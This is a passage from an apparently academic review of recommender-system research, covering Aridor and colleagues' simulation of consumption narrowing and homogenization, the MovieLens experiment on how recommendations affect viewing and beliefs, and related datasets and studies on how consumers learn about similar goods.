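The researchers measured narrowing by the distance between one choice and the next, which averages about 50 steps when choices are random. When ρ was 0, the distance was the same in all three regimes and stayed flat, because without correlation users learn nothing about other items from the ones they try and have no reason to stay close. When ρ was positive, users without recommendations chose items closer and closer together. Recommendation weakened this effect, but users still chose items closer together than they did under the oracle. Under the oracle, the distance grew over time, probably because the best items cluster around a few peaks and a user who takes those first has only scattered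 ones left.

The model reproduces the MovieLens pattern, but it explains narrowing differently from Nguyen's post, which calls it "the natural state of developing preferences". In the model, preferences are fixed. Users get stuck among films they know about, and they would watch a wider range if they knew about every film. The match with the 2014 data doesn't show which explanation is right, because Aridor and colleagues built the model to explain those data, and sharpening tastes would also produce narrowing.

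Users without recommendations chose films closer to those they had already watched when the correlation between neighbouring films (ρ) was stronger, and also when they were more averse to uncertainty. Higher ρ also raised these users' welfare, because they learned more about neighbouring films from each one they watched and could find good ones by themselves. Welfare with recommendations stayed flat as ρ rose, so the gain from recommendations shrank as users' own experience partly replaced advice.

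The welfare measure averages over a user's twenty choices, so it doesn't show whether the gain grows or shrinks across them, which matters for dynamic evaluation. The simulation also never switches recommendations off halfway. Users in the recommendation regime choose using both current advice and beliefs shaped by past advice, so withdrawing the advice is the only way to see how much of its effect lasts.

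### Why variety is a poor guide to welfare

In the simulation, variety is not a reliable sign that users are doing well, even if ignorance causes narrowing. The table gives the correlation between the variety of a user's 20 items, measured as the average distance between all pairs, and the average value she got from them.

| | Indifferent to uncertainty (γ = 0) | Strongly averse to it (γ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
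| No recommendation | Negative | None |
| Recommendation | None | Positive |
| Oracle | None | None |

The negative correlation between variety and welfare comes from users like the one with a low γ in the four-item example. They stay nearby after a film they like and jump to the other side of the catalogue after one they dislike, so a varied history mostly reflects films they disliked. Users who are strongly averse to uncertainty stay nearby in both cases, so the correlation disappears. If they also get recommendations, some of them leave for better items elsewhere, and for those users variety and welfare rise together. An evaluator who counts genres would therefore need to know which kind of user she is observing before treating an increase as an improvement.

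### More varied viewers who watch the same films

Recommendation also made users' choices more alike. Aridor and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, as Chaney and colleagues had. Two users who each picked 20 of the 200 items at random would share about two, for an index of 0.05. The index was highest with recommendation, lower under the oracle, and lowest without recommendation, when users' choices overlapped less than was good for them. The index rose with β, as it should, because people with more similar tastes should choose more of the same items.

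The algorithm in this model never retrains, so retraining cannot be the cause. In an invented example, Ann happens to start with crime films and Ben with musicals. Each finds something good, and without advice Ann goes on to watch four crime films and Ben four musicals. Both lists are narrow, and they have no films in common. If a recommender shows them the films that people in general value most, which are two crime films and two musicals, Ann replaces two of her crime films with musicals and Ben replaces two of his musicals with crime films. Both lists become more varied, but they are now identical. The advice has both effects because it leads everyone to the same films, including some outside the genre each person would have kept to.

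In the simulation, homogeneity with recommendation fell as ρ rose. At higher ρ, a user who likes one item tends to like the items around it too, and because taste is idiosyncratic, those items differ from user to user.

So the question "Do recommenders narrow consumption?" has two answers, which can conflict. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) also distinguish "homogenization", where people with different tastes consume similar content, from a "filter bubble", where people consume only what fits their existing tastes.

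### The gain over what she would have watched anyway

Recommender systems are usually tested on how accurately they predict, but accurate predictions do not always make useful recommendations. Suppose a user has just watched *John Wick* and loved it. A system that predicts well will predict that she will love the sequel, *John Wick: Chapter Two*, and recommend it. But she can work that out for herself and would probably have watched it anyway, in which case the recommendation did nothing for her.

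Aridor and colleagues propose to measure a recommendation by its marginal gain:

gain = value of what she chooses with the recommendation − value of what she would have chosen without it.

Suppose the consumer will watch two films this week. Without a recommendation, she would pick a sequel worth 4.5 stars to her and a routine action film worth 3.5. The service can recommend either the sequel or a comedy. The comedy would be worth 4.2 stars to her, but she expects only 3. If the service recommends the film with the highest predicted rating, it recommends the sequel, and she gains nothing because she watches the same two films as before. If it recommends the comedy and she believes the recommendation, she watches the comedy instead of the action film and gains 0.7 stars.

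If the service relied on its logs, it would make the wrong choice here, because they would show that she followed the recommendation of the sequel and rated it highly. To calculate the gain, the service needs to know what she would have done without the recommendation. Aridor and colleagues therefore want it to collect three things it normally doesn't record: what users believe about films they haven't seen, how those beliefs change after each film, and how averse users are to uncertainty.

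Earlier research on *serendipity* also tried to reward recommendations that are both unexpected and useful. Many serendipity measures count a film as unexpected if it differs from what the system knows the user likes, whereas the marginal gain depends on her beliefs. Recommending a film quite close to her past viewing can therefore gain a lot if she wrongly expected to dislike it, while there is no gain from recommending a very different film that she already planned to see.

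As stated, though, the measure covers only the next film she chooses. If the comedy teaches her that she enjoys comedies, she benefits in later weeks, and the 0.7 stars don't include that benefit. Unlike accuracy, the measure accounts for her current beliefs, but it is still static. A dynamic version would add up the difference over all her later choices.

### Users who plan ahead and advisers they do not know

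The simulated users are *myopic*: they choose whichever item looks best now and never try one just to learn about it. Aridor and colleagues assume this to keep the model tractable, but it probably accounts for some of the narrowing. Suppose a familiar genre gives a viewer 3.5 stars every time, and an unfamiliar one will give her either 2 every time or 4.5 every time, with equal chances. The unfamiliar genre averages 3.25, so a myopic viewer never tries it. If she has 20 films left to watch, trying it once loses her a quarter of a star on average, but half the time it gains her a full star on each of the other 19. A viewer who planned ahead would try it immediately, even without a recommender.

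The simulation makes a strong assumption about the recommender by giving it the exact common value of all 200 items from the start. The recommender therefore has nothing to learn from its users, and no training data that could introduce errors. This makes the simulation one of the cases where only beliefs adjust. The recommender also has access to each user's beliefs. The results would be the same if it told each user the common values and she updated her own beliefs, but she would have to take in 200 numbers and trust all of them.

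Real users get vaguer advice than simulated users do, and from systems they don't understand. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to recommendations from an AI whose workings, or data-generating process (DGP), are unknown to them. They recorded people's beliefs before and after each recommendation, collecting 60,252 pairs. People with extreme beliefs hardly changed them when the AI agreed and changed them a lot when it disagreed. People with intermediate beliefs changed theirs less than the people with extreme beliefs whom the AI contradicted. This fits the broad idea that beliefs respond to surprise, but it doesn't confirm the simulation's exact updating rule, because simulated users receive precise values from a source they know to be right.

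Recommendations may also change people's tastes, not just their knowledge. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users whose opinions move towards recommended content each time they click. If users click at a constant rate, the opinions in the population end up distributed much like the recommendations. If they click less and less, their opinions stay close to where they began. Users who adjust their clicking to how far their opinions have drifted end up in between, nearer to their original opinions. None of these users learn about match value, but their viewing records could look much like those of users who do. Aridor and colleagues make the converse point that when a recommender seems to have broadened someone's preferences, she may only have learned what they already were.

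### When the adviser wants a sale

The recommender in the 2020 simulation has no interests of its own. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026) models a platform that decides when to recommend a premium product, knowing how much better or worse the product is for the consumer than the alternative. The consumer knows the platform's policy and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. She can accept the product immediately or first pay to find out what it is worth to her.

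Suppose the premium product is equally likely to be worth 3 points more to the consumer than the alternative, 1 point less or 3 points less, and the platform earns more when she takes it. If the platform always recommended the product, she would lose a third of a point on average by accepting, so she would ignore the advice. It therefore recommends the product only in the first two cases. She then gains 1 point on average by accepting, so she accepts, even though half of the recommendations leave her worse off. Her beliefs are right on average, and nobody has deceived her.

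Half of the time, checking would save her from a loss of 1, so it is worth up to 0.5 to her. Consumers who can check for less than that do so and reject the bad recommendations, while the others accept without checking. In the earlier simulation, a recommendation gives every user all the information the system has about the common values, and so raises welfare. Here the platform reveals only enough information to make the sale, and the benefit to the consumer depends on how much she must give up to check. An evaluator who assumed that recommendations always carry full information would overestimate how much they benefit her.

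A profit motive can also affect how fast a consumer learns, as it does for the monopolist in the model by Della Lena and colleagues. In the 2020 simulation each film fully reveals its own value, but in their model a consumer who always has two goods together cannot easily tell which one she enjoyed. A provider who wants her to learn quickly, and who knows which goods she misjudges, offers those goods singly. A provider who wants to keep her from learning doesn't need to know her mistakes. It can offer goods in proportion to how central they are in the network of what people have consumed together. Della Lena and colleagues note that recommenders which favour popular goods do nearly the same thing, whether or not anyone intends it. The consumer keeps getting the same correlated mixture, so her estimates improve slowly. To speed up her learning, even a provider that doesn't know her mistakes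 would have to vary the mixture.

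## The MovieLens experiment: effects on viewing and beliefs

Researchers who study real viewers have to ask them what they expect of a film before they watch it, whereas a simulation can assign those beliefs. In 2021 Aridor and colleagues asked users of MovieLens, whose older records Nguyen and colleagues had used, for their beliefs and also controlled which films the site recommended to them. This let them measure how a recommendation changed what people watched and what they expected of films they had not seen.

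People go to MovieLens to find something to watch, watch it elsewhere, and come back to rate it. The site sells nothing, so it has no reason to favour one film over another. Its users have no reason to rate dishonestly, because false ratings would worsen their own recommendations. Each user's home page opens with a row of eight "top picks", showing each film's poster, title and predicted rating for that user. In the experiment, recommending a film meant putting it in this row.

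### Who took part

The researchers drew 4,572 users at random from those who had rated more than 100 but fewer than 3,000 films, including at least a few in recent months. The lower limit ensured that the algorithm had enough data on each user to make useful predictions, and the upper limit excluded extreme enthusiasts. Of the users they approached, 1,452 enrolled. The analysis covers the 1,006 who completed at least one survey and stayed in the study for at least a week.

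The participants were experienced film-watchers who agreed to answer repeated questions about films, and more than two thirds of the people approached did not enrol. Because the experiment compares films within each user, this self-selection doesn't bias the results for those who took part. But it is risky to apply the results to streaming users who have never rated anything.

### Three sets of films for each user

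For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them by predicted rating. They went down the list three films at a time, randomly assigning one to a control set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a recommendation set. Each set therefore had 250 films, and the predicted ratings in the three sets were almost the same. Top picks came only from the recommendation set.

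Suppose a user visits the site. She first reports anything she has watched since her last visit. She then sees the titles and posters of ten films and says whether she has watched each one. For each film she hasn't watched, she gives the rating she would expect to give it and says how certain she is on a five-point scale. Two of the ten films come from near the top of her exposure-only set, and two from near the top of her recommendation set. After the survey, she reaches her home page, where the two films from her recommendation set are among the eight top picks. At her next survey, she answers the same questions about these four films, provided she still hasn't watched them. The researchers then have her beliefs about two films before and after the site recommended them, and her beliefs at the same two dates about two similar films it did not recommend.

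The surveys also provide the exposure-only comparison, because asking a viewer what she expects of a film makes her think about it. The survey page omitted the predicted rating and had no link to a trailer or synopsis, so it brought the film to her attention but gave her almost no information about its match value. The difference in viewing between the control and exposure-only sets therefore measures the exposure effect, and the difference between the exposure-only and recommendation sets measures the information effect.

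The experiment doesn't perfectly separate the effects of information and exposure. A film stayed among the top picks until the user completed another survey, so she might see it on several visits, and some of the effect attributed to information could come from this additional exposure. But estimating how much she would enjoy a film takes more thought than glancing at a poster, so the surveys may have had a stronger effect than ordinary exposure would.

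*The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021), the plan for the experiment, specifies that the site will not use new information to update its recommendations of unseen films during the study. This largely removes algorithmic confounding and leaves only beliefs free to adjust. The plan is dated 11 May, six weeks after the first users joined but more than five months before data collection ended. The researchers aimed for an average of 20 surveys per participant but got about four, which left them with much less data on changing beliefs than they had hoped for.

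### What people watched

MovieLens cannot track whether users watch a film, so Aridor and colleagues used two measures of viewing. The rating measure counts a film as watched once the user has rated it, even if they saw it years ago. The robust measure requires that the user either had previously marked the film as unwatched or gave an approximate viewing date during the study.

The table shows the share of films that users watched, with the effects in percentage points.

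| Films compared | Measure | Baseline | Added by exposure | Further added by recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 for each user | Rating | 0.7% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All 750 for each user | Robust | 0.7% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Triples with at least one film surveyed or recommended | Rating | 1.2% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Triples with at least one film surveyed or recommended | Robust | 1.2% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Surveyed films of similar predicted rating | Rating | 1.7% | not estimated | 1.2 |
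| Surveyed films of similar predicted rating | Robust | 1.5% | not estimated | 1.2 |

Effects in the first four rows are relative to the control set, and those in the last two rows are relative to surveyed films without a recommendation. All are statistically significant at the 5% level.

The researchers prefer the robust estimate from the restricted set of triples. By this estimate, out of every 1,000 films in each set, users watched 12 in the control set, 14 in the exposure-only set and 32 in the recommendation set. In the regression, recommendation adds 1.8 percentage points to the 0.2 points from exposure, for a total increase of 2.0 points over the control set. The introduction to the 2022 draft instead describes the 1.8 points as the increase over the control set.

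The estimates from all 750 films are smaller because most of those films were never shown to the user. A user who completed four surveys would have seen about 30 of the 250 films in her recommendation set as top picks. Restricting the comparison to triples in which at least one film was shown leaves about one film in eight. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of a recommendation, though the tests in the 2021 plan compare the full sets. Even after the restriction, some films in the recommendation set had never been top picks, which probably makes the estimate too low.

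Recommendation increases viewing more than exposure alone in every comparison, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the measure. In the restricted triples, exposure accounts for a tenth of the total increase on the robust measure and nearly half on the rating measure. This is probably because a survey question prompts a user to rate a film she saw long ago, which the rating measure counts as a new viewing. If so, the robust measure is the better guide. For surveyed films, the estimated information effect is 1.2 points on both measures, which is reassuring because users answered the same questions about all of these films.

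None of the estimates show whether people watched more films in total. Suppose a user would have watched one film from each of the three sets during the study but, because of the top picks, she replaces the control film with a second film from the recommendation set. She still watches three films, but two more from the recommendation set than from the control set. Comparing films within a person therefore measures how strongly recommendations direct viewing towards particular films. This is the relevant measure for a rule against self-preferencing, which changes the films people see at the top of the page. It is less useful for testing the premise that recommendations raise consumption overall, which would require comparing people who get recommendations with people who don't.

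### What people expected

Users received no reward for accurate answers about unseen films. Aridor and colleagues argue that users had no reason to lie, which is plausible on a site that exists to help them. Careless answers are a greater risk, since a tired user can click through ten films without thinking.

To check the answers, the researchers looked at 402 films that users went on to watch. They regressed users' ratings on their expectations, without a constant term, and found that ratings were on average 1.007 times what users had expected. Expectations were therefore about right overall, but this is a weak test of whether users could tell good films from bad. If everyone had expected 3.5 stars from every film and the films had averaged 3.5, the result would have been about the same. A more demanding test supports the certainty scale. Users' expectations missed their eventual ratings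 by about 0.3 stars on average when they said they were completely certain, and by about 0.9 when they said they were completely uncertain. The team later made belief data from the site available to other researchers in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024).

Beliefs also predicted viewing. Among films in the exposure-only set, each additional star of expected rating was associated with a 1.1 percentage point increase in the chance that the user watched the film (1.0 with the robust measure). Complete uncertainty about a film, compared with complete certainty, was associated with a 3.0 point decrease (2.3 with the robust measure), about the same as expecting two or three fewer stars. This is consistent with viewers being averse to uncertainty, as the simulated consumers were.

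But the surveys did not randomise beliefs. The researchers describe this result as an association, yet treat it as self-evident that beliefs drive viewing. They are surely right that people watch films they expect to enjoy. It is less clear that uncertainty affects what people watch. A user who already plans to see a film may be more certain about it partly because her plan led her to watch the trailer and read reviews.

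### How recommendations changed beliefs

The 2021 plan predicted that recommending a film would make users more certain about it and move their expected rating towards the site's prediction. On average, neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Recommending a film lowered uncertainty, measured from 0 to 1, by 0.004 (standard error 0.004), and moved expected ratings 0.015 stars closer to the site's prediction (standard error 0.012).

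Aridor and colleagues then allowed the effect to depend on u, the user's uncertainty about the film before the recommendation. They estimated that

change in uncertainty due to recommendation = 0.017 − 0.034u.

The recommendation raised uncertainty by 0.017 for users who were completely certain (u = 0), had no effect in the middle of the scale, and lowered uncertainty by 0.017 for users who were completely uncertain (u = 1). One step on the five-point scale is 0.25, so the reduction for completely uncertain users is equivalent to about one in fifteen of them moving down a single step.

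Ordinary drift in people's answers was much larger than the estimated effect of the recommendations. By the same estimates, users who were completely uncertain about a film that the site did not recommend went from 1 to an average of 0.86 when they answered again. Careless answers would produce this kind of drift, because an answer at the end of a scale can only move inwards. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the effect of the recommendations at more than eight times the estimate.

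Expected ratings followed a similar pattern. Among completely uncertain users, a recommendation brought the expected rating about 0.055 stars closer to the site's prediction. For both outcomes, the variation in the effect with prior uncertainty is significant at the 5% level, but this does not show that the small net effect at maximal uncertainty differs from zero. Because the plan listed only the average effects, the variation is better treated as a finding to replicate than as a confirmed prediction.

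The average effect may be weak partly because the surveys miss the most persuasive recommendations. If a recommendation convinces a user to watch a film, she has no expectation left to report at the next survey. The recommended films that remain are those she has not yet watched. The researchers point out that this makes it harder to detect a fall in uncertainty.

This bias is limited, though, because few films drop out. Users watched recommended films about 1.2 percentage points more often than comparable surveyed films. If uncertainty about those extra films had fallen by half the scale, including them would change the average effect by only 0.006. But those films matter most, because a recommender could produce all of the extra viewing by greatly changing a user's beliefs about one film in 80 and leaving her beliefs about the other 79 alone, which would hardly change her beliefs on average.

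The changes that the surveys did record are too small to explain the extra viewing. Take a completely uncertain user, for whom the estimated changes are most favourable, and suppose that her expected rating moved entirely upwards. If changes in beliefs affected viewing as strongly as differences in beliefs predicted it, her chance of watching the film would rise by

0.017 × 3.0 + 0.055 × 1.1 ≈ 0.11 percentage points.

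The estimated information effect is 1.2 to 1.8 points. Most of it must have come from belief changes that the surveys missed, additional exposure on the home page, or something else about being a top pick.

Another result in the draft fits the information explanation rather badly. Recommendations raised viewing most for films users were already certain about. For a film a user expected to give 3.5 stars, the estimates imply a gain of about 3 points if she was completely certain beforehand, but only about half a point if she was completely uncertain. If recommendations worked mainly by resolving doubts, one would expect a larger gain when she was uncertain. Perhaps a doubtful film still seems too risky after a recommendation, while a little encouragement is enough for a film she has almost decided to watch. The top picks may also have often served as reminders, which would make part of the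 measured information effect an exposure effect.

This matters for how one models a recommender, but the consumer-side loop still holds. The experiment shows that recommendations affect viewing, which is the first link in the loop, and the loop doesn't require recommendations to change beliefs by themselves.

### Looking a film up

The researchers also used the site's logs to see who visited a film's detail page, which has the trailer, synopsis and cast. They excluded visits in the half hour before a user rated the film and any visits after the rating, since the user was probably there to rate it.

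Among comparable surveyed films, users visited the detail pages of 5.7% of those that were recommended and 1.2% of those that were not. In the restricted triples, recommendation added 4.1 percentage points to a baseline of 1.6%, while mere exposure added nothing. This is the experiment's clearest sign that a recommendation had an effect that a survey question did not. Part of the difference is mechanical, however, because users could click on a film on the home page but not in the survey.

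People mostly looked up films they already expected to like. Each extra star of expected rating was associated with a 1.3-point increase in visits, but users were no more likely to look up films they were unsure about. So they do not seem to have used the pages mainly to settle doubts about unfamiliar films.

Visiting a film's page between one survey and the next was associated with a fall of 0.055 in uncertainty and an expected rating 0.19 stars closer to the site's prediction. For users who began completely uncertain, the fall was about 0.105. (The draft gives 0.121, which leaves out an offsetting term of 0.016.) These changes are much larger than those from recommendation alone, but the researchers randomised recommendations, not visits, so the visits may not have caused them. For example, a friend's praise for a film could both lead a user to look it up and make the user more certain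 about it.

Even if each visit lowered uncertainty by 0.055, visits would change beliefs little on average because they are rare. A recommendation added 2.4 visits per 100 films between surveys, which would lower average uncertainty by about 0.001. Visits also do not explain why recommendations reduced uncertainty only among uncertain users, since that pattern hardly changes when the analysis controls for visits. However, the logs do not include searches elsewhere, and a user who sees an interesting title on MovieLens can easily look for the trailer on YouTube.

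### The later versions

The figures above come from the draft of November 2022. Aridor and colleagues revised the paper in December 2024 and retitled it *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*. The 2022 abstract emphasised that recommendations reduce uncertainty about the goods consumers are most uncertain about and lead them to look for more information. The 2024 abstract omits both findings and leads with the conclusion that the information effect is the stronger one, particularly among less experienced consumers. The abstract of the June 2026 discussion paper is almost identical. Neither of the later abstracts reports how much stronger the effect is among less experienced consumers, or how the researchers measured experience.

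The new result is plausible, because people who have seen fewer films have more to learn from advice. It also agrees with the 2022 finding that recommendations increased certainty only among users who were uncertain. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that recommendations raised viewing most for films users were already sure about, but both can be true because the new result compares different people, while that finding compares different films for the same person. A newcomer might respond more than a veteran to recommendations in general and still respond most to recommendations of films she feels sure about.

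Everyone in the experiment had rated more than 100 films, so the sample included no real newcomers. If the information effect grows as experience falls, it could be larger among new users of a service than among anyone in this sample. But a recommender also has the least data on new users' tastes, so the recommendations that influence them may be less accurate than those given to experienced users.

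## The MovieLens data on learning about similar films

The consumer-side loop depends on viewers learning about one film by watching another. Aridor and colleagues assume in their simulation that this happens. Comparing the beliefs recorded in the MovieLens experiment with each user's viewing history is a way to check that assumption.

### How far apart two films are

Aridor and colleagues measured similarity with the site's tag genome, which by then had 1,128 tags. Each film has a relevance score and an irrelevance score for every tag, both between 0 and 1. The researchers put all of a film's scores in one list, scaled the list so that the squares of its entries add up to 1, and took the straight-line distance between two films' lists. By this measure, the three films closest to *Lady Bird* are *Booksmart*, *Eighth Grade* and *Wildlife*.

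Distances can range from 0 to about 1.41, but most pairs of films are much closer than that. Suppose there were only two tags, "mafia" and "musical", and irrelevance were 1 minus relevance. If *The Godfather* had relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and *Frozen* had 0.1 and 0.9, they would be 1.25 apart. Adding 98 tags that fit neither film, such as "samurai", would reduce the distance to 0.16, because both films would have the same scores on those tags. With the real tags, films from different franchises are 0.269 apart on average and films from the same franchise are 0.154 apart, a difference of only about 0.115.

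### Similar films, similar expectations

Aridor and colleagues first compared 243,524 pairs of films for which the same user had stated her beliefs, allowing for general differences between users and between films. For each additional unit of distance between two films, expected ratings differed by a further 0.902 stars and uncertainty by a further 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both estimates are many times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences are small. Over a distance of 0.115, they come to 0.10 stars and 0.026, so a user's expected ratings for two *Godfather* films would be about a tenth of a star closer together than those for two unrelated films.

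This result fits the simulation's assumption but doesn't test it, because a viewer can hold similar beliefs about two films without changing both when she learns about one. She may expect to give every slasher film two stars. If she unexpectedly loves one, she might credit its director and still expect to give the rest two stars.

### Uncertainty near films already watched

The next test comes closer. The researchers took 18,006 combinations of a user and an unseen film and estimated

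uncertainty = b × distance from other films + user's usual uncertainty + film's usual uncertainty.

They measured distance in two ways, as the average distance to all the films the user had watched and as the distance to the nearest one. They then did the same with the films the site had recommended to her during the experiment. If people learn about similar films, b should be positive. The table gives the estimates of b, with standard errors in brackets, and 95% intervals calculated from them.

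| Distance from | Average distance | 95% interval | Nearest film | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films she had watched | 6.466 (0.679) | 5.14 to 7.80 | 3.134 (0.351) | 2.45 to 3.82 |
| Films the site had recommended | 0.695 (0.938) | −1.14 to 2.53 | −0.272 (0.500) | −1.25 to 0.71 |

Users were surer about films close to those they had watched, but it is harder to say how much surer. Taken literally, the coefficient of 6.466 means that one unit of distance raises uncertainty by more than six times the length of the uncertainty scale, which is impossible. Even over a distance of 0.115, the two coefficients for watched films imply changes in uncertainty of 0.74 and 0.36. In another regression in the same draft, users were only 0.073 less uncertain about sequels than about other films, although not all users will have seen the earlier film.

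Part of the answer is that these distances vary less than the distance between two random films. Someone who has watched hundreds of films has usually seen something fairly close to any film on the site, and her average distance from each unseen film will be similar. The draft does not report how much either measure varies, so we can't tell how large a typical difference is. This regression may also have used the original five-point answers, in which case a change of 0.36 would be 0.09 after rescaling, close to the figure for sequels. But this is a guess, because the draft describes uncertainty as running from 0 to 1 throughout.

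The feedback loop depends on how much watching one more film reduces a user's uncertainty about an unseen film. Suppose a user has watched 200 films, which are on average 0.269 from the unseen film, and the nearest is 0.2 away. She then watches one that is 0.154 away. The average distance falls by less than 0.0006, and the first coefficient implies that her uncertainty falls by 0.004. The nearest distance falls by 0.046, and the second coefficient implies that her uncertainty falls by 0.14, more than half a step on the five-point scale. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 40. Which is more accurate depends on whether people judge a new film by everything they have seen or by the one film it most resembles, and the experiment does not distinguish between these.

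### Films the site only recommended

Being recommended similar films had no detectable association with uncertainty. Based on the intervals, the coefficient for recommendations is at most about two fifths the size of the one for watching on the average measure, and less than a quarter on the nearest measure.

The comparison on the average measure does not settle whether users learn less from a recommendation than from a viewing. A user who answered four surveys had seen recommendations for about 30 films, so one more recommendation changes the average distance much more than one more viewing changes an average over 200 films. At the upper end of the interval, a recommendation for a film 0.154 away would lower uncertainty by 0.009, more than the 0.004 implied for a viewing. The nearest measure does not have this problem, and its interval rules out users learning as much from a recommendation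 as from a viewing.

This null result is to be expected, because recommending a film had no detectable effect, on average, on users' uncertainty about the film itself, so they had little to carry over to similar films. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether people generalise. It does suggest that if recommendations affect beliefs about similar films at all, they probably do so mainly by getting people to watch something.

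### Did viewing lead to knowledge, or knowledge to viewing?

Aridor and colleagues call these results tests of association, and the association could also arise because people watch more of the kinds of films they already know about. A horror fan reads reviews, watches trailers and talks about horror films with friends. This makes her sure what to expect from the ones she hasn't seen, and it has also led her to watch many others. The regression would give a positive coefficient even though her knowledge led to her viewing rather than the reverse. Adjusting for her usual uncertainty doesn't rule this out, because she may be unsure about films in general and well informed only about horror.

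The certainty scale may also partly measure strength of opinion, because people tend to be surest about films they expect to love or hate. They may have stronger opinions about the kinds of film they watch most, which could explain some of the apparent reduction in uncertainty.

A better test would use recommendations to change what people watch. For each user, the researchers could pick a region of the catalogue at random, recommend several films from it, and later ask what she expects of other films in the region that were not recommended. They would also ask about distant films, to remove any general drift in her answers. Because the region is chosen at random, users who were recommended crime films would, on average, know no more about crime films beforehand than users who were recommended musicals.

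Most recommendations do not lead to a viewing, which makes the effect of viewing on uncertainty about similar films hard to detect. Suppose watching a film lowers uncertainty about a neighbour by 0.14. Recommending one film raises the chance of watching it by about 2 percentage points, so it would lower average uncertainty about the neighbour by only 0.0028. For an 80% chance of detecting this, a study needs a standard error of about 0.001. With 8,854 answers, the experiment's estimate of the effect of recommendations on uncertainty had a standard error of 0.004. Reducing that to 0.001 would take 16 times as many answers, or about 140,000. Recommending ten similar films at once would require far fewer. If their effects added up, the chance of watching one would rise by 20 points, and about 1,400 answers would be enough. But users might learn something about crime films just from seeing ten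 of them on the home page, and the test would then attribute that learning to viewing.

Assigning people films to watch would avoid both problems. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, suggest this design for a different purpose, to compare people's forecasts with those of algorithms. If half the participants watched the film they were assigned, a few hundred answers would be enough to detect a change of 0.14.

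Changes in viewers' expected ratings would reveal more about learning than their uncertainty does. If a viewer expected to give *The Godfather* four stars and gave it two, learning would lower her expected rating for *Part II* but not for *Frozen*. Prior knowledge can explain why a horror fan is sure about horror films, but it cannot easily explain why disappointment with one would lower her expectations of the next. The published tests measure only uncertainty and use only each user's first answer about a film, so they cannot detect such changes.

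### A larger collection of beliefs

The same team later collected beliefs from users across the whole site. From March 2023 to May 2024, the second row of the MovieLens home page showed eight films and asked users what they expected of any they had not seen. According to *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, the team drew three films at random from a pool that mixed popular, acclaimed, recent and randomly chosen titles, took four from the hundred films the algorithm ranked highest for that user, and added one new release. The pool at first held about 10,000 films. In July 2023 the team reduced it to about 1,100 because so few people were answering that there were too few beliefs about each film.

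The site made 3,004,020 requests and received 28,457 beliefs, fewer than one per hundred requests. The beliefs came from 3,199 users and covered 7,518 films. Another 19,182 users never responded. Films' popularity and the spread of their ratings had almost no relation to the response rate, so the main risk is an unrepresentative sample of users rather than of films. The release also includes 1.7 million ratings by the users who responded and logs of what the site recommended to them.

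These data are least useful for studying recommendations. The team left the site's normal recommendations in place instead of randomising them, and for the average user, only 9.5% of the films with a recorded belief appeared among her recommendations. The dataset paper describes its estimates of how beliefs predict viewing as quantitatively similar to the experiment's, but the coefficient on uncertainty is −0.134, compared with −0.030 in the experiment. Both coefficients are negative, but they would give very different estimates of the strength of the feedback loop.

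Chen and colleagues used the dataset to test whether people know what they will like. In 551 cases, a user stated an expectation and then rated the film at least a day later. Users' expectations had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and at most 0.59 for the algorithms the researchers trained. Films that users expected to rate half a star averaged 0.7 stars, and those they expected to rate five stars averaged 4.5. Users therefore predicted their ratings well on a more demanding test than the experiment's own check on expected ratings.

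The 551 cases are a small and selected part of the data. Users later rated about 10% of the films they expected to give five stars, but fewer than 1% of those they expected to give one. The "unseen" label is also not fully reliable. For 238 of the 26,020 distinct expectations, the user had rated the film at least a month before saying she hadn't seen it, typically about four years. Chen and colleagues removed these from the main comparison. They also weighted the remaining cases to resemble the films users never rated, which did not weaken the result.

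Two of their findings bear on learning about similar films, and they point in different directions. One of the trained algorithms predicts a rating from the user's ratings of the 20 most similar films she has rated, where similar means that other people rate them alike. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with her later rating, so a viewer who generalised from similar films would often be right to do so. But when the researchers tried to replace a user's expectation of a film with her earlier expectations of similar films, the earlier ones added nothing detectable to what the algorithms already knew. Her current expectation, added on top, cut the squared error by a further fifth. Much of what people believe about a film seems to be specific to that film, which limits how much a neighbour could teach them. (This is indirect evidence, since the earlier expectations were about films they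 had not watched.)

Because the dataset has dates, researchers could test for learning directly. They could take users who rated a film after stating an expectation of it, and check whether the surprise changed what they later expected of similar films. The test would probably be weak, because there are 551 surprises and few repeated answers about the same neighbour. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) describes a separate collection that could help with the horror fan. Participants predicted their ratings of unseen films and reported whether they had never heard of the film, were familiar with it, or were very familiar with it from reviews and trailers. If viewers have clear expectations of a film they have never heard of, and those expectations follow their experience of similar films, reading about the film cannot be the reason.

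### Meals and laboratory tables

Evidence that people generalise is stronger outside film. Schulz, Bhui and colleagues (2019), in *Structured, Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in Real-World Consumer Choice*, studied about 1.6 million orders by 195,000 customers of a food-delivery service. They compared models in which a customer learns about each restaurant separately with models in which she generalises, using features such as price and delivery time to infer what similar restaurants will be like. In the models with generalisation, customers have the same kind of Gaussian beliefs as the simulated film viewers. These models predicted customers' choices better. The study did not randomise what people ate, but it followed the same customers from order to order, so it could relate their choices to earlier experiences.

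It also found that customers tended to try restaurants they were more uncertain about, whereas MovieLens users tended to watch films they were surer about. A likely reason is that people who discover a good restaurant can order from it again, which makes the risk of trying it more worthwhile, but most people watch a film only once. If so, the direction of the loop may depend on the type of good. Where people seek out uncertainty, becoming surer about a group of similar goods could make them less inclined to try another.

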